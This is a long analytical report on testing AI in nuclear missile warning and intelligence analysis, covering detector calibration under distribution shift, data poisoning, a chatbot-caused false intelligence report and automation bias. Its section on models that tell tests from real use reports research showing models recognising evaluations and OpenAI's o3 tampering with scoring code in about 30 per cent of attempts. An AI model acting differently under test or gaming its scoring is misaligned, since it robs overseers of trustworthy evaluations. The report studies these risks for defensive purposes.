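A system's reliability has to be assessed again after every update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further testing a new version would need in the case of cars. After 69 million clean miles with one version, an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the next version is no worse needs about 19 million more, while one who is only 80 per cent sure needs about 170 million, more than the original version required. Since retraining can change a model's behaviour in unrelated cases, it would be hard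 to justify being 99 per cent sure that a retrained model is no worse.

Launches also stop being useful as test data once developers learn that their software missed them, because the developers will train the software on them. Collecting 299 new launches takes four or five years, but the software may need updating every time an adversary fields a new missile. The best compromise is probably an independent body that keeps the test set, reports only overall scores and adds new launches as they occur. Developers who can request those scores often enough will still learn something about the test set.

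Passing all eight parts would justify letting the software advise crews, but not letting it delete tracks or declare an attack without another check. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cited draft British nuclear guidance under which safety-critical software could not be assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The same caution would suit a warning system, however well it scores on benchmarks.

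### Models that can tell a test from real use

Language models learn a general concept of a test because their training data contain many tests and much discussion of them. A classifier trained on infrared tracks has no such concept, although it can learn to exploit flaws in a simulation. This difference matters for testing the general-purpose models that armed forces are trying out for intelligence analysis and decision support.

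In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that scored it. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 concluded that both kinds of behaviour had become more common. None of this research involved nuclear warning, and a model's ability to spot a test doesn't prove that it will act differently in one.

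The 3/f rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how the system behaves in use, so it no longer applies if a model acts differently when tested. If the model is more careful under test, ten million extra tests would only show more precisely how it behaves under test. Cheating is easier to deal with, because testers can keep the answers and the scoring program out of the model's reach, record everything it does, and inspect its successes as closely as its failures.

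A model may also learn to associate mass nuclear attacks with tests, because every one in its training data is fictional, simulated or part of an exercise. It might then treat a real attack as another drill, or recommend something drastic as if nothing real were at stake. Nobody has published a test of either possibility on a warning system.

Parallel operation offers some protection, because live data give a model few clues that it is being tested. But live data will almost never include an attack, so testers would have to add simulated attacks to the real tracks and make them as convincing as possible. Something close to this happened by accident at NORAD in 1979, so the simulated attacks should go only to a separate copy of the system, with no connection through which its output could reach a command post.

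## How AI detectors fail on unfamiliar or deceptive data

A detector's test results apply only to data like those in the test. A new missile, a new sensor or an unusual sun angle can make the data it receives in use differ from its training data, a change engineers call distribution shift. Public experiments on satellite and infrared images show that this shift can multiply a detector's errors while its confidence scores stay high. Armed forces don't publish results for their own systems, so the public experiments can help identify which failures to look for, but not how common they would be in a warning system.

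### How a detector turns an image into a score

Most learned detectors are neural networks, which are calculations with very many adjustable values. During training, a program feeds in labelled examples and adjusts the values until the outputs match the labels. A typical infrared detector then gives each pixel of a new image a score from 0 to 1 and reports a target wherever the score passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. A classifier of radar echoes or missile tracks similarly gives each class, such as "missile" or "cloud", a score.

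The class scores look like probabilities because the last step, usually a formula called softmax, makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Here z_k is the network's raw score for class k. If the raw scores are 4 for "missile" and 0 for "cloud", the confidence in "missile" is 98 per cent. Halving both raw scores gives 88 per cent, although the image and the decision are the same. The formula does not ensure that 98 per cent of such events are missiles. Calibration is how closely the network's confidence matches how often it is right, and testers have to check it on data with known answers.

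A classifier's scores can also mislead when real events are rarer in use than they were in training. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, it might be well calibrated on that mix, so that 99 per cent of the tracks it scores at 99 per cent are real. But American crews see 1,200 false tracks for every real one. At that ratio, only about 8 per cent of the tracks scored at 99 per cent would be real.

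### Where learned detectors do better

Older detectors follow rules that engineers wrote and need few or no training examples. For example, *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) explains that operational fire-detection software looks for spots hotter than their surroundings, then applies rules to remove sunglint and hot surfaces. The Soviet satellites had a similar problem with sunlight in 1983.

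On familiar images, however, learned detectors are much better than rule-based ones. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six rule-based methods on NUDT-SIRST, a public set of 1,327 infrared images containing small targets. The methods found 59 to 78 per cent of the targets, and their false targets covered 77 to 480 pixels per million. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 neural networks on part of the same set and tested them on the rest. The networks found 96 to 99.5 per cent of the targets, with 2 to 57 false pixels per million. The two teams may have used different rules to match reported targets to real ones, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

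Learned detectors can keep some of this advantage in new scenes. Fu and colleagues trained 16 existing networks on two datasets and tested them on a third, NUAA-SIRST. The networks found 93 to 97 per cent of the targets, compared with 83 to 91 per cent for the rule-based methods. Other sensors provide similar evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports superior results from a learned radar detector in difficult noise. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a conventional filter that produces too many false alarms when used alone in satellite searches for methane leaks.

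### What a change of scene or sensor does

The table shows how one network, SCTransNet, performed on NUDT-SIRST after training on different images. Of the rule-based methods, LIG found the most targets on NUDT-SIRST.

| Detector | Training images | Targets found | False pixels per million | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCTransNet | NUDT-SIRST | 99.5% | 2.4 | Pang and colleagues |
| SCTransNet | IRSTD-1K | 81.8% | 93 | Pang and colleagues |
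| SCTransNet | Two other datasets | 76.7% | 63 | Fu and colleagues |
| SCTransNet, modified to resist shift | Two other datasets | 85.4% | 29 | Fu and colleagues |
| LIG | None | 78.4% | 171 | Fu and colleagues |

In the tests by Pang and colleagues, training on the other dataset raised the share of missed targets from one in 200 to almost one in five, and made the false-alarm area about 39 times larger. All 14 networks lost accuracy, and none found more than 89 per cent of the targets.

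When Fu and colleagues trained networks on only one other dataset, LIG, an older method, found more targets in NUDT-SIRST than any of the networks, though with more false alarms. Fu and colleagues describe the older methods as insensitive to shifts in the data but prone to error everywhere. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review of 30 years of research, warns against looking for a single best method, because different methods suit different environments.

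A shift in the data doesn't always make results worse. Networks trained on IRSTD-1K did better on a set of mostly sky scenes than on IRSTD-1K's own test images, which include woods and buildings. Training on difficult scenes can therefore help with easier ones.

Adding more varied training data does not reliably solve the problem, however. In *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) list equipment, temperature, humidity and lighting among the causes of shift. When they trained networks on a mixture of datasets and retested them on the IRSTD-1K dataset, the false-alarm area of one network, UIU-Net, rose from 62 to 7,009 pixels per million, while that of another, SCTransNet, hardly changed. A contractor that adds data from a new satellite to its training set could get either result.

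Most of these tests use single images of dim objects, whereas a warning satellite follows a bright plume over time. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that an ICBM's plume would be about 780,000 times stronger than the noise in a sensor in geosynchronous orbit. This design calculation ignores sunlit cloud, but it suggests that software is more likely to misclassify a large missile's plume than to miss it. The infrared tests also change the targets, sensors and backgrounds together, so they can't show how much a new missile or an unusual sun angle would reduce the software's performance by itself.

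### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

If a detector's confidence fell as it became less accurate, users would at least have some warning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with 16 image-processing models. They trained a small final layer on each model to classify satellite and aerial images, for instance by land use, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy on clean images was 84 per cent.

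| Corruption | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Nobody knows the true probability for a single image, so testers sort predictions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, as *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) explains. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error averages the gaps:

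ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. On clean images, Lehmann and colleagues measured an average error of less than 0.04. Under level 3 cloud, the error rose to 0.40 for models first trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for models first trained on everyday photographs. Nearly all the models became overconfident. With an error of 0.40, a model's average confidence might be 75 per cent when only 35 per cent of its predictions are correct.

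The specialised models were more overconfident, so training on the right kind of image does not necessarily make confidence scores safer. The cause is uncertain because the two groups also differed in size and design. Tests on clean images were also nearly useless for choosing a model that would be well calibrated under cloud. The correlation between the models' calibration rankings on clean images and under level 3 cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

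These losses aren't a reliable estimate for missile warning, because the corruptions were simulated and sometimes extreme, and developers would train a warning system on cloudy scenes. Lehmann and colleagues also cite EarthShift, a benchmark that tested eight satellite-image models on real changes of place, sensor and date and found losses of roughly 15 to 20 per cent. It measured accuracy but not calibration, so it can't show whether real changes cause as much overconfidence as simulated ones.

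### Measures that a standard could use

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, says the US has no known agreed metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. Research on detectors offers three candidate metrics.

**Calibration error** is the simplest measure, but a single average can hide missed launches. Suppose software labels every track false with 99.9 per cent confidence. On the American mix of tracks, it would be right 99.92 per cent of the time, so its calibration would be almost perfect even though it missed every missile. A standard should therefore set separate limits for real launches and false tracks, and for clean and degraded data. Developers may not have these figures, since Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration measure in any of 152 papers on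 satellite-image models.

**The detection rate for unfamiliar inputs** measures how well software flags data unlike its training examples. Testers first set a limit on how often the software may wrongly flag familiar data, then find the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches. At a limit of 1 per cent, crews who see 6,500 tracks a month would get about 65 unnecessary flags, or two a day. If the software caught 80 per cent of unfamiliar missiles at that setting, it would still treat one in five as familiar.

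*GEPC* (2026) applies this kind of test to radar images. It treats patches of open sea as familiar and patches containing ships as unfamiliar. The ships come from the same image collection and from another. A new missile would probably be harder to flag than a ship, because it may look more like known missiles than a ship looks like the sea. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) says that detecting unfamiliar data has received "relatively little attention" in remote sensing.

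The curve of error against abstention shows whether a model leaves to others the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose software classifies 1,000 tracks and gets 100 wrong. It then abstains on the 100 tracks it is least confident about and leaves them to the crew.

| Tracks left to the crew | Errors among the other 900 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 it got wrong | 0 | 0% |
| A typical random 100 | 90 | 10% |
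| 100 it got right | 100 | 11% |

Repeating the calculation for every possible share of abstentions gives the whole curve. Lehmann and colleagues measured how far each model's curve was above the best possible one, so a perfect score is zero. The average was 0.038 on clean images and 0.187 under level 3 cloud. As the corruption became more severe, the benefit of abstaining on the least confident 10 per cent of answers disappeared, and for a few models abstaining made the remaining answers slightly worse. A rule that sends only low-confidence tracks to a crew could therefore fail when the data are strangest.

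### Deliberate deception

An adversary might try to deceive a detector by altering what its sensors pick up or by tampering with its training data (data poisoning). Both differ from ordinary distribution shift because the adversary deliberately looks for the detector's weakest point. A classifier that fails on only one natural event in a million may still fail every time against an adversary who has found that case. Average results and calculations of how many tests are needed therefore provide little assurance against deception.

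Different actors would want to deceive a detector in different ways. A state planning a first strike would want its rival's detector to miss the attack. It would seldom want to cause a false alarm, since the rival might launch in response, but a third party might want to cause one. Repeated false alarms could also lead crews to distrust real warnings.

Poisoning is hard to detect if the test data come from the same archive as the training data, because the same tampering could affect both. Records from a state's own warning satellites are easier to protect than text and images gathered from the internet. But an adversary partly controls what even genuine records contain, because it decides which missiles to test where foreign sensors can see them.

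The evidence on deceptive data is weaker than the evidence on unfamiliar data. The Federation of American Scientists' report calls the risk of data poisoning "still high", but this is a workshop's opinion rather than a measurement. Lehmann and colleagues found only one satellite-image model, HyperSIGMA, whose developers reported tests against both deliberately altered inputs and ordinary corruption. In their own tests, random noise at level 3 cut average accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent. This suggests that such models may also be vulnerable to deception, since an adversary able to choose the disturbance could do at least as much damage.

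Confirming detections with a second kind of sensor that runs separate software is probably the best protection, because an adversary would have to deceive both in ways that agree. Keeping a sealed copy of older training data would also help investigators find out when tampering began.

### What the defences have achieved

Training networks to resist distribution shift helps somewhat. When Fu and colleagues modified SCTransNet, its false-alarm area on NUDT-SIRST fell by more than half and its detection rate rose by almost nine percentage points, but it still missed 15 per cent of the targets.

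Correcting the confidence scores afterwards has worked less well. Lehmann and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number chosen on clean data. Under level 3 cloud, the specialised models' calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five separately trained final layers gave uneven results, and for one model it reduced the error at level 3 but increased it at level 5. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a newer method, but it doesn't cover cases where the relationship between the input and the right answer changes, such as a new missile whose track resembles a familiar harmless event.

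Checks based on physics are more promising. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* describes a system in which a neural network flags possible gas plumes and a physical model of how gas absorbs light scores them. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone. In two years of data from the EMIT instrument on the International Space Station, it found 157 methane releases missing from earlier results. Warning software could similarly check whether a hot spot accelerates as a missile would. The accepted range of acceleration would have to be wide enough that the check doesn't reject new weapons.

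Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible labels and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. Developers set aside n labelled examples and measure how badly the model's output fits the right label in each. For an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the misfit ranked (n + 1)(1 − α) from the smallest, rounded up. For each new event, the software lists every label whose misfit is no greater than the cut-off. The guarantee is:

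P(the list includes the right label) ≥ 1 − α

A list of "missile or cloud" would show the crew that the software can't distinguish between the two. Developers have to calculate the guarantee separately for real launches, because a 99.9 per cent guarantee across all tracks could be met even if the software missed every missile. A 99 per cent guarantee on real launches requires at least 99 recorded launches, or about a year and a half of American data.

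The guarantee assumes that new events and the set-aside examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. The first launch of an unfamiliar missile breaks this assumption, but the software would still report a 99 per cent guarantee. Lehmann and colleagues mention conformal prediction but did not test it. Their result for temperature scaling, which also relied on clean examples, is a reason for caution. Some versions of conformal prediction can adjust for shift, but they require either information about how the new data differ or the right answers soon afterwards, and neither might be available in a surprise attack. Conformal prediction is therefore best suited to familiar launches, with a separate test for unfamiliar data to determine when the guarantee no longer applies.

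## Language models in nuclear-related intelligence analysis

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

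A chatbot is a conversational form of a language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next words. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes how a chatbot affected a military operation. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about a ship's manifest, or cargo list, and an analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the military officials who received it treated it as regular intelligence. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that aircraft were already in the air.

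A late human check stopped the operation. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, describes how officials examined the report more closely just before the planned boarding and discovered both the chatbot's role and its mistake. Nobody has explained what prompted them to look. If the military requires such a review before every boarding, the safeguard worked, but if one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

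### How strong the evidence is

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not give the ship's destination. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew of the error.

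The identity of the cargo matters most. Many pumps, valves and metal alloys have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the chatbot may have drawn a bad inference from a true description. It may also have misread the manifest or invented the item. Better source-checking would quickly catch an invented item, but catching a bad inference from a real document requires someone who understands the equipment.

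Dozens of headlines repeated the story, but they add almost no evidence because they trace back to the same four people. Some also changed it. CNN's "components of a nuclear weapons program" became "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* refers to a "misidentified ship", although the chatbot got the cargo wrong. Three senators have asked for inspector general investigations, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that their letter relies on public reports and does not independently establish what happened.

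The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. American intelligence has also been wrong about a Chinese ship without using AI. In 1993 the United States accused the freighter *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. The dispute ended in embarrassment, though it didn't take place during a war and China had agreed to the search. Because such errors also happen without AI, a single AI failure can't settle whether AI makes analysis worse. That would require comparing error rates with and without it.

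Strategic warning comes partly from analysts who combine fragments of information into reports, so the case CNN describes is relevant even though it did not involve missile warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used across nuclear command may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of a situation. A report that warheads had left storage could create false confidence in the same way as the report on the ship.

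### How a guess becomes a finished report

A language model that lacks a fact can still write a fluent sentence that appears to state one, which developers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI's Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to scoring. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10 per cent sure still raises its expected score by guessing. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, which is the same arithmetic as the 90 per cent threshold for launching on an alarm.

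A language model that combines sources can produce a false claim even when every source is accurate. Suppose a caller in an intercepted conversation says that "the parts" are aboard a ship, and a trade website lists a past order by the buyer for uranium enrichment equipment. A model might write that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment. That claim appears in neither source, but a reader who sees only the model's sentence can't tell which details came from the intercept and which from the website.

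Repeated summarising can also make a claim sound more certain. If an analyst writes that cargo is "possibly" nuclear-related, and each of four successive summaries has a 20 per cent chance of dropping the qualifier, there is a 41 per cent chance that the last one will still include it. People drop qualifiers too, but AI makes it easy to produce more summaries.

The second use of AI in the ship case probably did as much damage as the first. An answer in a chat window looks provisional, but Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of CNN's article, describes the standard report as the kind of document military officials trust. That trust made some sense when such a report took an analyst hours of work with the sources, but the format is no longer evidence of that work once software can produce it in seconds.

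Several reports can repeat the same error if they all rely on one chatbot answer. Suppose the chance that a particular ship is carrying nuclear components is 1 per cent before any reports arrive, and that a report saying so is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 9 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 91 per cent. If all three repeat the same chatbot answer, the chance is still 9 per cent, but an official who doesn't know this may think the claim is very likely true.

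Many intelligence reports can rest on one unreliable source. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence circulated about a hundred reports from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories were false. Shared language models could make this problem harder to spot. An opinion article summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* argues that the CIA, the State Department and the military will probably use the same underlying models, so several agencies could agree because their models made the same mistake. This prediction describes a common-cause failure, which can also defeat two missile sensors.

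A model can also mislead by passing on outdated information. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. The senators' letter cites reports, not yet publicly confirmed by investigators, that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. According to The Decoder, Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI work, believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A source trail would help only if it included each source's date.

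### How often models get facts, sources and probabilities wrong

Public tests of commercial models are relevant because armed forces use similar ones. Hindustan Times reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, describes Pentagon plans to put technology from companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX on classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis".

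OpenAI published the following results with the paper by Kalai and colleagues. They come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The models answered without searching the web.

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, but the second made roughly a third as many errors because it declined to answer half the questions. Ranking them only by correct answers would put the more error-prone model first. These rates would not carry over to an analyst's work, because a model makes fewer mistakes when it is given the relevant document.

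The problem persists when models have access to documents. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reports a study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31 per cent and a major accuracy problem in 20 per cent. Sourcing problems included citations that did not support the claim beside them. Answering questions about the news resembles analysis of public sources, but the journalists tested free consumer products, which are not the best available.

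Models do much better at forecasting. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081. The best models did better than the general public. If the institute's trend line held, models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

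A model can have a good average score and still be overconfident. KalshiBench (2025) tested five leading models on 300 prediction-market questions and found all of them overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.12 to 0.40. These errors are no better than those of the image models under simulated cloud. The figures are rough because the test had only 300 questions, but they are a reason not to take a model's stated confidence of 95 per cent literally.

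Neither forecasting test can show how well a model would judge preparations for a nuclear attack. A program that always put the chance of an attack at zero would get an almost perfect Brier score until an attack happened. Testers could learn more by giving models old intelligence files on exercises that analysts mistook for preparations for war and on real preparations they missed.

AI has also found things that analysts missed. Fortune (2024) describes how a contractor, some years before ChatGPT, used AI to analyze unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking and found twice as many suspect companies as people did without it. Language models are suited to searching for leads because an analyst can discard the bad ones, but acting on a lead that no analyst has checked is dangerous.

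All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But the number of errors also depends on how much people use the software. TechRadar reports that 1.3 million personnel sent tens of millions of prompts to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, in five months. If they sent 20 million, and one prompt in a million led to a false report that somebody acted on, there would be four such reports a month. Most of the prompts presumably had nothing to do with intelligence, and nobody has linked GenAI.mil to the ship case. However, the New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon promoted the platform for both research and formatting documents, the two tasks the chatbot performed in that case.

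### What American analytic standards require

US intelligence agencies already have rules against most of these faults. The rules stem from a law Congress passed in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failures over Iraq. The Director of National Intelligence issued the main current versions in 2015, before chatbots were in general use.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. It also defines the terms they use for likelihood.

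| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely, probable | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certainly, nearly certain | 95 to 99% |

The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence for the judgement is. Analysts must not combine the two in one sentence, because "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. A language model can use the approved words without having estimated any probability. An agency could check how reliable a model's judgements are by collecting its past "almost certainly" judgements. If the first 59 all proved correct, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that such judgements are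 right at least 95 per cent of the time.

Directive 206 requires analytic products to cite the reporting behind their judgements, usually in endnotes, and to describe what affects each source's credibility. Where appropriate, a summary statement also assesses the sources as a whole. Citations let a reader notice when three reports share one origin, if each one cites the original intelligence and not another summary.

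Under these rules, a report on the ship should have explained how the analyst identified the cargo. Directive 203 covers methods, so the explanation arguably should have mentioned the chatbot. But the directives may not have applied, because they bind the intelligence agencies and this analyst worked for a military command. The report also may not have counted as an analytic product. Officials told CNN that no single standard exists for checking AI output. The Pentagon has six tenets for responsible AI, but they come from a memo and not a department instruction, as the government auditor Alissa Czyz points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

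### A rule for AI-assisted reports

The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet that requirement or prove that it had. A workable rule would make errors visible and keep them from leading directly to action.

| Provision | What it would require | Likely effect in the ship case |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | State whether AI searched for material, summarised it, drew the conclusion or wrote the text | Officials would have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
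| Traceable sources | Link every factual claim to a dated original passage, which a named person has read; mark claims without one as inferences | The analyst would have had to find the words that identified the material |
| Independent confirmation | Before force or a change in nuclear alert, obtain a second source that the same model has not processed, and have someone outside the original team read the evidence | The review would have come before aircraft took off |

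Labelling is the weakest of the three because, once every word processor includes AI, nearly every report will carry a label and readers will stop noticing them. The label should therefore say what the AI did, since software that corrects spelling poses much less risk than software that identifies cargo. The label should also stay with the claim when someone copies that claim into another report.

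Tracing sources takes time, and the main reason for using AI is to save time. Some of CNN's sources said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts were more inclined to trust it. The agencies could limit the work by requiring a full trace only for claims that a recommendation depends on. They should also keep the prompts and the model's answers. According to FedScoop, the National Archives already tells agencies to retain AI results as records if they rely on them to make decisions. An outside team could then audit a random sample of reports. If it checked 299 and found support for the central claim in every one, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all reports lack it.

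The best argument against requiring confirmation is that it can delay a true warning. How much the delay matters depends on how soon commanders must act. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so a few hours spent rereading an intercept would rarely matter, and a warship could follow the ship meanwhile. Reports that an adversary is dispersing missile launchers may leave less time. Commanders could respond to an unconfirmed report with steps that are easy to reverse and hard for the adversary to mistake for an attack, such as moving a satellite's camera, but they should wait for confirmation before raising the alert level of nuclear forces.

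*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Shen Yi of Fudan University, who similarly warns of the risk of putting speed before verification. The outlet has an obvious interest in highlighting American mistakes, but the argument applies equally to Chinese analysts, whose internal standards are not public.

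Rules for analysts would not cover a leader who asks a chatbot directly. Two members of Congress, citing public reports, wrote to President Trump that in December 2025 he had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. That is an intelligence question, and the answer would have reached him without an analyst, a source list or a second reader. Intelligence agencies can't forbid a president to ask a chatbot, but they could offer to answer the same question in a sourced report before he acts on the chatbot's answer.

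## What human operators can be relied on to catch

Most plans for AI in warning systems, like the official pledges of human control, keep a person "in the loop" who must approve what the software proposes. The best evidence that this works is that officers such as Petrov recognised past alarms as false.

But people also caused or spread some of those alarms. In June 1980, officers put bomber crews on alert and escalated a threat conference even though the sensors had detected nothing. In 1995, nobody passed Norway's notice of a rocket launch to the Russian radar crews.

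NORAD's officers recognised the 1980 error because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. An operator who sees only a machine's conclusion has much less to check it against. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to give leaders more time if designers apply it well, but warn that in a crisis users could defer to it rather than use their own judgement.

### What a person needs, and the minutes available

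To correct a machine, a person needs time to check its output, information from another source, the competence to judge that information, and permission to disagree. The table compares these needs with the illustrative timeline for a thirty-minute missile flight.

| Need | Warning crew | President |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two minutes for a first judgement | About ten minutes, or none if the flight takes 20 |
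| Independent information | No second kind of sensor until radar confirms, some six minutes later | Only what officers and advisers pass on |
| Competence | Experience of test launches and exercises, but not of a mass attack | Probably little practice in questioning sensor data |
| Permission to disagree | Depends on the rules, and on how commanders treat crews who turn out to be wrong | Complete |

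If false alarms take as long to resolve as Barrett and colleagues estimate, about 56 per cent would still be unresolved after two minutes, when the crew has to make its first judgement. The crew therefore needs a way to report that it is unsure.

Until radar data arrive, a crew checking an AI's label has only the infrared data that the AI used. The crew might notice that the AI has misread a good image, but would struggle to notice that the image itself is misleading.

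The president has full authority to disagree with an assessment but is the person least able to check it. Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events, and that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how. Strategic warning usually allows more time, but this helps only if somebody uses it to examine the sources. In the Chinese ship case, somebody did so just before the boarding.

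### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described that source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

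Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes both good and bad changes, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. Participants also had good reason to accept help, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

When the advice came from an AI, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch, at a predicted rate of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting of AI, although a comparison between different people is weak evidence of what a course would do.

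Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9 per cent, but these percentages appear to be based on all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

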